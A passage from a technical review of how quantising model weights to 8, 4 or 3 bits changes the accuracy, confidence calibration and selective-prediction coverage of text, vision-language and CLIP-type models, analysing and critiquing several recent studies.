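| | 4 | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| | 3 | 0.617 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.495 |

Both models were already overconfident at 16 bits, and 8 or 6 bits made little difference. At 4 bits, the smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy while its confidence rose slightly. At 3 bits, its confidence rose by another 8 points, although its accuracy was no better than guessing. The larger model's confidence fell by 30 points at 3 bits, but its accuracy fell by 41, so its overconfidence rose by 11 points. In every row, the expected calibration error that Khan and colleagues report matches the overconfidence to within 0.001, so underconfident bins contributed almost nothing to it.

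Random noise on each question does not fully explain these results. At 4 bits, the smaller model chose option A in 78% of cases, regardless of its content. Its errors favoured the same letter across questions, whereas the formula $\Phi(-m/s)$ assumes that they average out to zero. When Khan and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over four orderings of the options, with each option appearing once in each position, accuracy rose by 12.6 points and the calibration error fell from 0.332 to 0.087. Much of the excess confidence must therefore have come from the option's position.

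A large original margin also gave less protection than the formula implies. At 16 bits, reordering the options did not change the smaller model's answers to the questions with the largest margins. At 4 bits, reordering changed those answers 51% of the time. For the larger model, the rate rose from 2% to 17%.

As a control, Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same average size. At the 4-bit noise level, overconfidence was 0.223 for the smaller model and 0.319 for the larger one, both higher than at 16 bits. Random weight errors are therefore enough to increase overconfidence. The size of the effect is hard to predict, though. The larger model lost 17 points of accuracy with random errors and 6 with rounding, and a second random draw for the smaller model lowered its accuracy by a further 5 points.

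The measured overconfidence also depends on how confidence was calculated. In the 3-bit version of the larger model, the four answer letters together received only 7.6% of the next-token probability. The mean confidence of 0.617 comes from rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. Without this rescaling, the chosen letter's mean probability would be at most 0.076, far below the accuracy of 0.266, and the model would look underconfident. In visual question answering, the model can usually generate any token, and MaxProb involves no such rescaling.

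### Evidence from larger text models

Small models are probably an unusually hard test of quantisation. Shewale and colleagues quantised existing Qwen3-based reward models with NF4, and the share of decisions with margins below $2s$ was 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights but 7.0% at 8 billion.

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence from larger models. They used GPTQ to quantise several text models to 4 bits and tested them on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible ending to a short text. Quantisation changed confidence most on items where the original model had low confidence.

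The same error in every margin would produce the pattern that Proskurina and colleagues found, so the pattern does not show that rounding disturbs the logits of uncertain items more than others. A small shift in the margin changes the confidence $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times the shift. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, about fourteen times smaller.

In their four models of about 7 billion weights, the mean probability of the correct ending fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points, while mean confidence in the chosen ending changed by at most 0.3 points. For LLaMA-7B, confidence went from 96.8% to 96.5%, and the calibration error rose by 4 points from 37.8. Confidence also barely changed in the 4-bit Qwen models, despite the damage from quantisation.

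Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found less cause for concern. They compared five text models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with LLM.int8() and at 4 bits with NF4, on five datasets with one-word answers. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4%. Confidence mostly stayed the same or fell slightly at 4 bits. Calibration error stayed level or rose in two Qwen2.5 models and tended to fall in Mistral-7B.

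The accounting rule helps explain these mixed results. With 4-bit Llama-2-7B, accuracy on a toxic-comment recognition test fell by 14% and confidence by 13%. If both figures are percentage points, overconfidence rose by only one point, even though the model became much worse at the task. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the same model's confidence fell by 11%. Singh and Sajjad do not list this case among their large accuracy losses, so overconfidence there probably fell. Their results are good evidence against a general claim that 4-bit quantisation makes models more overconfident, but they are consistent with the collapse of the smallest Qwen model. Most of their models lost little accuracy, and unless confidence rises, overconfidence cannot grow by more than the loss of accuracy.

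Averages over all questions can hide what happens to the answers that compression has made wrong. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines facts that models with 8 or 9 billion weights got right before compression and wrong afterwards. Under mild compression, including 4-bit GPTQ, the models lost 22 to 35% of their previously correct answers. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in the new wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6.

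Wu and colleagues had already recalibrated the confidence by fitting an order-preserving curve to separate questions, so these values are not simply leftover overconfidence from the original model. The values show that many newly wrong answers have the same confidence as answers with an even chance of being right, so a threshold that rejected all answers at that confidence would also reject many right ones. They don't prove that the compressed model is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets half of its answers at 0.5 confidence wrong. However, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 26% of these questions correctly even before compression, so a confidence of 0.5 is well above its average accuracy.

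At 2 bits, confidence in the lost facts fell almost to zero with GPTQ and AWQ but stayed around 0.4 with OmniQuant, another data-aware method. Where accuracy and confidence both fell to near zero, the calibration error shrank because it measures the gap between them.

Mild quantisation may harm ranking less than these averages suggest. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits. At both precisions, AUROC was highest for arts, followed by history, geography and science. But quantisation lowered AUROC from 0.668 to 0.629 for geography and raised it from 0.680 to 0.710 for arts.

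The order of the domains on another measure, the M-ratio, changed completely after quantisation. The M-ratio divides the information in the model's confidence by a measure of its task performance, and it becomes unstable when that divisor is small, as it was here. The stable AUROC order is not strong evidence either, because two random orders of four domains match one time in 24. Cacioli also generated answers by random sampling, so some of the differences may be due to sampling rather than quantisation.

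### What carries over to images

A multimodal language model uses the same softmax function to produce answers from logits, so the formulas for margins and confidence apply unchanged. The accounting rule holds for any model. Until someone measures them, we can only infer how large $s$ is at each bit width, whether margins shrink, and how many visual questions have small margins. The text-only results make a large rise in overconfidence plausible at 3 bits, where accuracy can drop sharply, and much less likely at 8 bits.

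The assumption that rounding errors average out to zero is especially doubtful for images. Rounding made the small Qwen model favour the letter A. In visual question answering, if rounding weakens the influence of the image more than that of the text, it could instead make a model favour the answer that the question's wording suggests, such as "tennis" for a question about sport. Testing this requires experiments that include images.

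A direct test would record the logits of the 16-bit model's two leading answers to each VQAv2 question, then record the logits of the same two answers in each quantised version, whichever answer that version gives. (For longer answers, one can compare the first token at which they differ.) Fitting a line to the old and new margins would separate systematic shrinkage from noise and give an estimate of $s$. One could then group the questions by original margin and compare confidence, accuracy and the share of changed answers across the groups.

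If the selection effect matters, confidence should rise on the questions that were nearly tied, without a matching rise in accuracy. If shrinkage dominates, the slope should be below 1 and confidence should fall most clearly on answers with large margins. If quantisation biases the model towards the question's wording, the model should more often give the same answer to both images in VQAv2's pairs of similar images with different answers.

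## Accuracy and confidence at 8, 4 and 3 bits

In a February 2026 workshop paper, Kurz and colleagues measured both accuracy and confidence on questions about images. They quantised Qwen2-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B to 8, 4 and 3 bits, using the data-free method HQQ and the data-aware method MBQ at each bit width, and compared the twelve resulting models with the 16-bit originals.

They rounded only the weights and used greedy decoding, so any change in an answer comes from the rounding and not from random sampling. The confidence score is MaxProb, and the results below are for VQAv2. (Kurz and colleagues also tested less familiar questions, and a Selector in place of MaxProb.)

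### From 16 bits to 4

At 8 bits, almost nothing changes with either method. At 4 bits, the model needs roughly a quarter of the original memory, and accuracy falls by 0.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the model and the method. Kurz and colleagues recommend 4-bit MBQ combined with the Selector as the best compromise between size and reliability.

The step sizes make this pattern plausible. Over the same range of weights, the steps of a 4-bit grid are 17 times as wide as those of an 8-bit grid, and the steps of a 3-bit grid are about 36 times as wide. If the noise in the answer margins is proportional to step size and still small at 4 bits, 8-bit rounding should change about one seventeenth as many answers as 4-bit rounding.

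Going from 4 bits to 3 roughly doubles the quantisation step again. In the previous section's two-answer example, doubling the noise made confident switches from a right answer to a wrong one about 80 times as common. Losing that bit could therefore reduce accuracy moderately but do much more damage to the confident answers that selective prediction relies on.

### At 3 bits

Kurz and colleagues found that 3-bit HQQ lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 2.9 points but halved its coverage at 1% risk. The table compares this model with Idefics3-8B under 3-bit MBQ. ECE is in percentage points.

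| Model and method | ECE at 16 bits | ECE at 3 bits | Coverage at 1% risk, 16 bits | Coverage at 1% risk, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HQQ | 3.5 | 9.1 | 42.6% | 21.2% |
| Idefics3-8B, MBQ | 5.1 | 3.9 | 23.6% | 7.2% |

If Qwen2-VL may get no more than 1% of its answers wrong, the 16-bit version can answer 426 of 1,000 questions and the 3-bit version can answer 212. When both versions must answer all 1,000 questions, the 3-bit version gets only 29 more wrong.

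Idefics3 did much worse with HQQ, and its accuracy dropped to 64.0% and its coverage at 1% risk to 0.1%. On a test set the size of the one Whitehead and colleagues used, 0.1% would be only about 106 questions. The model still answered most questions correctly, but its confidence scores were no longer good enough to select a useful number of answers at 1% risk.

A single error near the top of the ranking cannot explain that result, because coverage at 1% risk would be higher if the risk had fallen to 1% at any later point. Among the most confident 5%, 10% or 20% of answers, more than 1% must have been wrong. The confidence score could still contain a lot of information. For example, the most confident fifth of answers could have an error rate of 3%, compared with 36% overall, even with coverage at 1% risk close to zero.

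At 3 bits, MBQ left Idefics3 with 7.2% coverage, while HQQ left it with almost none. Even with MBQ, the model lost more than two thirds of its original coverage, so the sample images reduced the loss but did not make the model's confidence dependable at this limit.

### How much of the lost coverage is lost ranking

Lower accuracy explains part of this loss because it lowers the coverage ceiling, which is $a/(1-r)$ for accuracy $a$ and risk limit $r$. For Qwen2-VL with 3-bit HQQ, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, which lowered the ceiling at 1% risk by $2.9/0.99$, or about 2.9 points. Coverage would have fallen from 42.6% to 39.7% if it had stayed the same distance below the ceiling, or to about 41% if it had stayed the same fraction of the ceiling, for any starting accuracy above 70%. It actually fell to 21.2%, so worse ranking accounts for 18 to 20 of the 21.4 points lost.

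For Idefics3 quantised to 3 bits with HQQ, 64.0% accuracy limits coverage to 64.6%. Partial credit makes the true limit somewhat lower, but it would still be more than twice the 16-bit model's coverage of 23.6%. The 3-bit model therefore had enough correct answers to match that coverage, but it did not rank enough of them above its errors.

A few confident errors are enough to cause a loss of coverage like this. At 1% risk, the 16-bit Qwen2-VL answers 426 of every 1,000 questions, with about four errors allowed. Rounding adds a net 29 wrong answers per 1,000. If just four or five of these fall among the 426 most confident answers, the error rate there doubles to 2% and the confidence threshold has to rise. An even spread would put about twelve there, so coverage can drop sharply even when the new errors are much rarer among confident answers than among the rest.

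Differences between unquantised models are a second basis for comparison. Wieczorek and colleagues trained two sizes of BEiT-3, a vision-language model that chooses its answer from a fixed list of 3,129. With a standard optimiser, the larger version was 5.0 points more accurate than the smaller (78.6% against 73.6%) and its coverage at 1% risk was 13.6 points higher (32.2% against 18.6%), or 2.7 points of coverage for each point of accuracy. The ratio was 1.9 between the smaller BEiT-3 and ViLT, a weaker model in the same study.

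Qwen2-VL lost 7.4 points of coverage for each point of accuracy. A loss of 2.9 points of accuracy would have reduced coverage by only 5 to 8 points at the ratios Wieczorek and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the models differ in design and the ratio need not be constant, but the gap is large. Rounding to 3 bits seems to harm confidence more than using a somewhat weaker model would.

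In Kurz and colleagues' 3-bit results, Qwen2-VL lost half of its coverage but less than one twentieth of its correct answers. They call the loss proportional, but these results contradict that description if it means that reliability falls in step with accuracy. The description is easier to defend at 8 bits, where neither measure changes much.

### What the calibration error leaves open

Kurz and colleagues also conclude that ECE rises as the number of bits falls. This is true of Qwen2-VL with HQQ, but Idefics3 with 3-bit MBQ has a lower ECE than the 16-bit original (3.9 compared with 5.1). Judged by ECE alone, the 3-bit model's confidence is more reliable, but the model can answer less than a third as many questions at 1% risk.

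ECE can fall even when more of a model's most confident answers are wrong. Suppose that a model's most confident answers have an average confidence of 0.98 and 99% of them are right, which leaves a gap of 0.01 in that bin. After quantisation, the average confidence is the same but only 97% of the answers are right. The gap is still 0.01 and the bin's contribution to ECE has not changed, but the error rate has tripled from 1% to 3%. Better calibration in the less confident bins could then lower the total ECE.

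The two unquantised BEiT-3 models also had almost the same ECE, 0.041 and 0.039, although the larger one covered nearly twice as many questions at 1% risk. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) likewise reports that lower precision does not systematically worsen calibration in CLIP-type models, which match pictures with texts and do not generate answers.

For Qwen2-VL, ECE rose from 3.5 to 9.1 points as accuracy fell by 2.9, but ECE has no sign. If all the bins erred in the same direction, one can work out what must have happened to mean confidence:

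| Direction of the error at 16 bits | Direction at 3 bits | Change in overconfidence | Change in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | +5.6 | +2.7 |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | +12.6 | +9.7 |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | −12.6 | −15.5 |

If some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, the change could lie anywhere between +12.6 and −12.6 points.

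The first row is the most likely. Kurz and colleagues describe MaxProb as often overconfident, and in the small text models of Khan and colleagues, overconfidence accounted for all of the ECE at every bit width. If the same is true here, the 3-bit Qwen2-VL became slightly more confident on average while getting more answers wrong. But rounding may instead have shrunk the margins and made the model underconfident. The mean confidence of each version would show which happened.

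### A small model in NF4

Ferdous studied a more common case, the 4-bit format NF4, by running Qwen2-VL-2B at 16 bits and in NF4 on the same 100 photographs of food, with four dishes to choose from. Each photograph appeared in 19 versions, one clean and 18 with defects such as blur, glare or poor light. The table gives averages over all 19 versions. AUROC and AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve) both use the mean token probability as the confidence score.

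| | 16 bits | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.017 | 0.048 |

Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but a right answer now had an 80% chance of ranking above a wrong one, down from 95%. The lower accuracy explains very little of the increase in AURC. With perfect ranking, the area would be 0.005 at 90.4% accuracy and 0.007 at 88.8%. That difference is about 6% of the actual increase of 0.031. (The calculation is approximate because accuracy varied between versions of the photographs.)

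ECE would not have shown this loss of ranking. It stayed between 0.01 and 0.07 across all the models and confidence scores that Ferdous tested, and he concludes that it does not distinguish between them. As with Idefics3 in 3-bit MBQ, calibration error was low even though confidence had become much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Here this happened at 4 bits, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

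Part of the drop in AUROC may come from a change in the format of the replies. Ferdous asked the model to write its answer on one line and a confidence figure on the next. At 16 bits, 99% of the replies contained a usable figure, but in NF4 only 64% did, because the model often wrote just the name of the dish.

The reply format also affects the token probabilities. In a two-line reply, Ferdous averaged only the probabilities of the answer tokens, which follow the word "Answer". In a bare reply, the dish's name comes first, so the probability of its first token also depends on how likely the model was to follow the requested format. A model could be certain that the picture shows beignets and still assign that token a low probability, because "Answer" was also a likely first token.

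The scores of the two kinds of reply are therefore not quite comparable, and ranking them together could lower AUROC even if the model's ability to detect its errors had not changed. Computing AUROC for the two-line replies alone would show how much this matters. The sample is also small. At about 90% accuracy, 100 photographs produce only about ten errors per version, so a few misranked errors can change the result.

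Larger models may withstand quantisation better. Ferdous also ran Qwen2-VL-7B in NF4, which reached 93.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.98, both higher than the 2B model's scores at 16 bits. For a fixed memory budget, he recommends a larger quantised model over a smaller one at full precision. His results support that choice for these photographs, but he did not test the 7B model at 16 bits, so they do not show how much quantisation affected it.

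### Which answers change

Rehman and Shafique showed in September 2026 that accuracy also barely changes at 8 and 4 bits in the newer models Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B and Idefics3-8B. They compared each model at 16 bits with its NF4 and LLM.int8() versions. Besides MMStar and POPE, they used HallusionBench, a test with misleading pictures, and three parts of AMBER, which asks whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to each other. Each version answered 25,667 questions.

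Five of the six quantised versions stayed within 2 points of the original on MMStar. The average over the other five tests never moved by more than 0.43 points. Rehman and Shafique then compared the answers question by question, counting those that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. If quantisation had no overall effect, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, so a clear imbalance is evidence of a real gain or loss. After they corrected for running 36 such comparisons, ten remained significant:

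| Model | Test | Format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | AMBER, existence | 8-bit | 4 | 52 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL | AMBER, existence | NF4 | 14 | 77 | +1.28 |
| InternVL3 | AMBER, existence | NF4 | 27 | 65 | +0.77 |
| Idefics3 | AMBER, existence | NF4 | 67 | 127 | +1.22 |
| InternVL3 | AMBER, relations | NF4 | 20 | 46 | +1.56 |
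| Idefics3 | POPE | 8-bit | 87 | 46 | −0.46 |
| Idefics3 | POPE | NF4 | 257 | 145 | −1.24 |
| Qwen3-VL | POPE | NF4 | 149 | 78 | −0.79 |
| Idefics3 | AMBER, attributes | 8-bit | 148 | 100 | −0.63 |
| InternVL3 | MMStar | NF4 | 74 | 43 | −2.07 |

Half of these effects are improvements. Quantisation made the models slightly better on one test of which objects are in a picture and slightly worse on another. A shift towards one of the answers would explain this more simply than a general loss of visual ability. For example, if rounding made a model more likely to answer "no", its score would rise on a test where "no" is usually right and could fall on one where the correct answers are more evenly split. Khan and colleagues found such a bias in a small text model, which favoured option A after quantisation. Comparing the share of "yes" answers before and after rounding would be an easy way to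 check.

Three of the ten significant effects occurred at 8 bits, with LLM.int8(), though all three were smaller than one point. They qualify the finding by Kurz and colleagues that quantising to 8 bits makes almost no difference. LLM.int8() rounds the activations as well as the weights, whereas Kurz and colleagues left the activations at 16 bits.

The significance test detects only imbalances, so the other 26 comparisons may also contain many changes that cancel out. Among the ten effects in the table, the share of answers that changed ranges from 1.1% for Qwen3-VL on AMBER's existence questions at 8 bits to 7.8% for InternVL3 on MMStar in NF4. The share is likely to be higher at 3 bits. *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* implies that about 12% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to a different set of questions moved between right and wrong with MBQ.

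Idefics3 seems more sensitive to quantisation than the other models. In NF4, 402 of its 9,000 POPE answers changed between right and wrong, compared with 227 for Qwen3-VL. This fits with its collapse under 3-bit HQQ in Kurz and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that its top answers are nearly tied on more questions, but neither study measured the margins.

Rehman and Shafique did not measure confidence either, so their results don't show whether the changed answers had high or low confidence. Idefics3 got 257 POPE answers right at 16 bits and wrong in NF4. If a program accepted the more confident half of the model's 9,000 answers, a 1% risk limit would allow 45 errors. The new errors alone would exceed that limit if more than about one in six of them were in the accepted half. If nearly all of them had low confidence, they would not harm selective prediction. The software chose each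 answer by comparing the model's scores for the possible replies, and those scores would have been enough to calculate confidence.

In a separate test, Rehman and Shafique asked the models to describe 1,004 pictures in up to 256 tokens. Qwen3-VL reached the limit in 79.1% of its descriptions at 16 bits and in 73.1% in NF4, so quantisation can change the length of a reply as well as its content. For long answers, comparing MaxProb before and after quantisation would partly measure this change in length.

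### A 4-bit model that is always sure

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, reports what looks like an extreme case of overconfidence after quantisation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B in NF4 answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2 with an average confidence of 0.999 and a confidence of at least 0.9 on every answer, but 55.6% of the answers were right. The ECE was 0.443, which equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy because all the answers fell into the same bin.

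If these confidence figures are accurate, the model's confidence is nearly constant and therefore useless for selective prediction. There are several reasons not to attribute this to quantisation, and some reason to doubt the figures.

Most importantly, Erol did not measure the same model's calibration at 16 bits. He compared the model with SmolVLM2-500M, which differs in size and design as well as precision. SmolVLM2 was less overconfident, with an ECE of 0.228 on the same questions, but Erol says the difference cannot be attributed to any one of these factors. Because SmolVLM2 ran at 16 bits, its result also shows that a model can be badly overconfident without quantisation.

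Erol ran the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to test its accuracy on 100 images, both clear and blurred. The 16-bit and NF4 versions each scored 97% on the blurred images. On the clear images, the 16-bit version again scored 97%, while the NF4 version scored 100% because Erol had chosen only images that it answered correctly when they were clear. He nevertheless interprets the NF4 version's drop from 100% to 97% as a sign that NF4 makes the model more sensitive to blur.

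Erol also calculated confidence differently, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, whereas Kurz and colleagues used the product. His examples show that the models often replied in full sentences. When asked how many wheels were visible, Qwen2.5-VL wrote a sentence about two wheels on a motorcycle in the foreground. Only one word of that sentence answers the question, and the rest is mostly easy to predict, so this mean can be high even when the model gives the number a low probability.

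Full sentences do not explain a value as high as 0.999, though. Erol also had the model caption 2,000 photographs, and its average confidence was 0.998. For a 20-token caption, a geometric mean of 0.998 implies a total probability of $0.998^{20}$, or 0.96, so the model would write exactly the same caption about 96 times in 100 samples for the same photograph. That is hard to believe, because a photograph can be described in many ways.

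The probabilities may therefore have been calculated wrongly. Some decoding software divides the logits by a low temperature before converting them into probabilities. This does not change which token ranks first, but it makes that token look almost certain. For instance, if there are only two tokens and their logits differ by 1, the leading token has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. Erol's definition does not specify whether he took the probabilities before or after such a step. He acknowledges that the result may be partly an artefact, but suggests that the cause is the sharply peaked probabilities of short answers. He also argues that any reasonable confidence measure would give the same result, which is doubtful if the probabilities had already been sharpened.

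The scoring adds further uncertainty. Erol counted a reply as right if it contained the reference answer as a string of letters, or if the reference answer contained the reply. This rule can count wrong replies as right. When asked whether some boats were seaworthy, Qwen2.5-VL replied that it was not possible to tell from the image. The reply counted as wrong because the reference answer was "yes", but it would have counted as right if the reference answer had been "no", because "not" contains "no". The rule can also count right replies as wrong when they use a different word from the reference. Because all the answers were in one bin, each percentage point of error in the accuracy changes the ECE by one percentage point.

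Quantisation is also unlikely to be the main cause, judging by results for a closely related model. Kurz and colleagues found an ECE of 3.5 points for Qwen2-VL-7B at 16 bits and 9.1 points with 3-bit HQQ. Erol's figure of 44.3 points is almost five times the 3-bit result, even though 4-bit rounding is less coarse. In Ferdous's test of Qwen2-VL-7B in NF4, token probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones almost perfectly. The test used multiple-choice questions and a model one generation older, but it still shows that NF4 does not make every model of this size assign equally high confidence to all its answers.

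One could separate these explanations by running Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16 bits and in NF4 on the same 2,000 questions, asking for one-word answers, grading them with the official VQA score and taking probabilities directly from the model's logits. If the 16-bit version also gave every answer a confidence of 0.999, quantisation would not be the cause. If its confidence varied and the NF4 version's did not, Erol would have found a much more serious effect than any that Kurz and colleagues measured.

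## Cases in which quantisation improves calibration

Idefics3's calibration error fell at 3 bits, even though the model could then answer far fewer questions at 1% risk. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and presented at ICML 2026) reports over 700,000 evaluation runs on CLIP-type models, which match images with texts. Quantisation often lowered these models' calibration error and sometimes raised their accuracy too. This is the strongest evidence that quantisation does not always make a model's confidence less trustworthy.

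### How a CLIP-type model picks a caption

CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training brings the two lists close together when the text describes the image. According to *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024), the original CLIP was trained on 400 million filtered image-text pairs from the web.

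To classify a photograph, the user supplies a list of captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP gives each caption $t_c$ a logit, which *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes as a scale times a similarity:

$$L_c = \tau \cdot \operatorname{sim}\bigl(\phi(x), \psi(t_c)\bigr).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the encoded image, $\psi(t_c)$ is the encoded caption, and $\tau$ is the fixed logit scale. The model's confidence is its highest softmax probability. Suppose $\tau$ is 100 and the similarities are 0.28 for the dog and 0.25 for the cat. The logit margin is then 3 and the confidence is 0.95. If rounding lowers the first similarity to 0.27, the confidence drops to 0.88. Because $\tau$ is large, small errors in the encoders can change the confidence a lot.

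CLIP can only choose from the list, and each caption gets one score. Bouguerra and colleagues tested no models that generate their answers.

### What the 700,000 runs cover

The study applied 16 quantisation methods to ten models (several versions of CLIP and the related models SigLIP, ALIGN and CoCa), producing more than 8,000 quantised models. Eight of the methods are post-training, and the other eight are forms of quantisation-aware training, which retrains the model. Some runs quantised only the image encoder, and others quantised both encoders. All the methods round activations as well as weights, so "8-bit" here means W8A8, a harsher setting than the weight-only int8 of Kurz and colleagues.

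In one sweep of 20,160 runs at W8A8, nearly 40% had a lower ECE than the 32-bit original, and 8.5% of all runs had both lower ECE and higher accuracy.

These shares show that rounding doesn't always damage calibration, but they are weak evidence that it tends to help. Let $d$ be the original model's overconfidence (negative if it is underconfident), and let $\Delta$ be the change in $d$ after rounding. If all the confidence bins err in the same direction, ECE equals $|d|$, and it falls only when

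$$|d + \Delta| < |d|.$$

For calibration to improve, $\Delta$ must have the opposite sign to $d$ and less than twice its magnitude. If rounding shifted $\Delta$ up or down at random, ECE would fall in at most half of the runs, and in fewer if many of the models were already well calibrated. Random shifts might therefore produce a share of about 40%.

In roughly 31% of the runs, ECE fell without any gain in accuracy. Some of these runs may involve underconfident models whose ECE fell only because their accuracy dropped closer to their confidence.

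### Rounding with and without further training

The average results depend heavily on whether the method retrains the model. With post-training methods, ECE rose by 98% when the text encoder was quantised too. With quantisation-aware training, it was 5% lower than in the 32-bit originals. For models trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection of images and texts from the web, ECE rose by 49%. These changes are relative, so a 98% rise would take an ECE of 5 points to 9.9. The averages include only the quantised models that Bouguerra and colleagues count as successful.

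They attribute the damage from text quantisation to the logit scale $\tau$, which was fitted during training to the similarities between two unquantised encoders. If both encoders are quantised, each introduces its own errors, so the similarities change and the old scale no longer fits. Further training can adjust the model to the new similarities.

Among post-training methods, accuracy was higher when the quantised image encoder's output stayed closer to the original's (a correlation of 0.32). Among the retrained models that beat the original's accuracy, the correlation was −0.32, so larger accuracy gains tended to accompany larger differences from the original's output.

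It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement comes from rounding and how much from training. Further training can change CLIP's confidence without any rounding. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) compared seven tuning methods on 11 datasets and found that the tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes they had trained on and overconfident on new ones. In an earlier version of the paper by Bouguerra and colleagues, a single image-caption pair was enough to adapt a model to quantisation, which is some evidence that the gains do not come from new knowledge. But training on one pair can still shift the logits. A clean control would give the 32-bit model the same extra training and compare it with the quantised model.

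In a further step after quantisation, Bouguerra and colleagues refitted the logit scale on separate data, which reduced the models' average ECE to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the 32-bit originals. This comparison favours the quantised models because the originals kept the scale from their first training. Refitting would probably have improved the originals a good deal too, since Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that one fitted temperature per CLIP model works across datasets and prompts.

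### Quantisation as a low-pass filter

Bouguerra and colleagues explain their results by comparing quantisation to a low-pass filter, which removes the fine variation in a signal and keeps the coarse. Their argument has four steps:

1. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits what the model represents into components and orders them from strongest to weakest.
2. The strong components tend to carry coarse properties, such as the overall shape of an object. The many weak ones carry fine detail and texture, but also noise and quirks of the training data.
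3. Rounding errors barely affect the strong components but drown the weak ones.
4. The model's predictions therefore depend more on coarse properties. This helps when the lost detail was unreliable and hurts when the answer depended on it.

A small example shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose rounding adds noise with a variance of 1 to every component. Signal then makes up 99% of the total variance in a component whose own variance is 100, but only half in a component whose own variance is 1.

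To test this explanation, they had the original and the quantised model classify images using one band of components at a time. They conclude that quantisation damages the weak components and makes the model rely more on the strong ones. The poster for *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* also reports that quantised models have less energy in the weak components and more in the strong ones than the originals do.

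The energy result is consistent with a filter, but not quite the one described in the third step. Independent noise would add energy to the weak components, so something else must shrink them. Rounding could do this, because it sets values smaller than half a quantisation step to zero, and so could the further training.

An earlier test also only partly supports the filtering account. For the first version of the paper, Bouguerra and colleagues computed the two-dimensional Fourier spectrum of the image encoder's feature maps, in which high frequencies correspond to edges and texture. In a small CLIP model at 6 bits, post-training quantisation strongly weakened the high frequencies, as predicted. In a larger one at 8 bits, the error formed a ring in the middle frequencies. Further training removed the ring and left a small error across the whole spectrum. The filtering is therefore clearest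 with coarse rounding and no retraining, but the best calibration results come from 8 bits with retraining.

Even if quantisation acted as a perfect low-pass filter, that alone would not explain better calibration, because losing fine detail can make a model less sure of its answer but can also remove evidence against that answer.

### The starting direction

Bouguerra and colleagues propose that quantisation noise acts as a regulariser and "dampens the overconfidence typical of foundation models". They use this to explain why ECE often fell in models trained on curated data, such as WIT, the collection behind OpenAI's original CLIP models. But their reliability diagrams show that before quantisation the LAION models were overconfident while the WIT models were underconfident, and reducing an underconfident model's confidence makes its calibration worse.

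Two made-up models show what each starting point predicts. Both have an accuracy of 0.70, and all their bins err in the same direction.

| Starting point | ECE before | ECE if only confidence falls, by 0.05 | ECE if only accuracy falls, by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident (mean confidence 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Overconfident (mean confidence 0.80) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Quantisation improved calibration in the WIT models and worsened it in the LAION models, the opposite of what damping would produce if it were the main effect. The results match the last column, in which confidence rises relative to accuracy, as it did in Khan and colleagues' small text models. This shift would improve calibration in initially underconfident models and worsen it in overconfident ones, so it could explain both halves of the CLIP result.

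The accuracy figures give some support to this reading. Among the smaller CLIP models, the LAION version lost much more accuracy than the WIT version, and a large loss of accuracy is enough to raise the ECE of an overconfident model. Bouguerra and colleagues think small models trained on noisy data have no spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Across their models, the loss from post-training quantisation correlated strongly (0.91) with the loss from deleting weights at random. In the larger models, however, the gap in accuracy between the two training sets disappeared, so lost accuracy may not account for the whole rise in ECE.

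*An Underexplored Dilemma Between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* found that quantisation was most likely to change the low-confidence predictions of image classifiers, so overconfidence could partly protect a model's accuracy. This would lead one to expect the opposite of the accuracy pattern in the overconfident LAION model, where any such protection was insufficient.

Bouguerra and colleagues have offered other explanations. In the first version of their paper, they argue that quantisation-aware training moves confidence towards the middle because it shrinks large logits and enlarges small ones. That could help an underconfident model if most of its answers have low confidence. But it should also help an overconfident model with many high-confidence answers, and the LAION models' calibration got worse.

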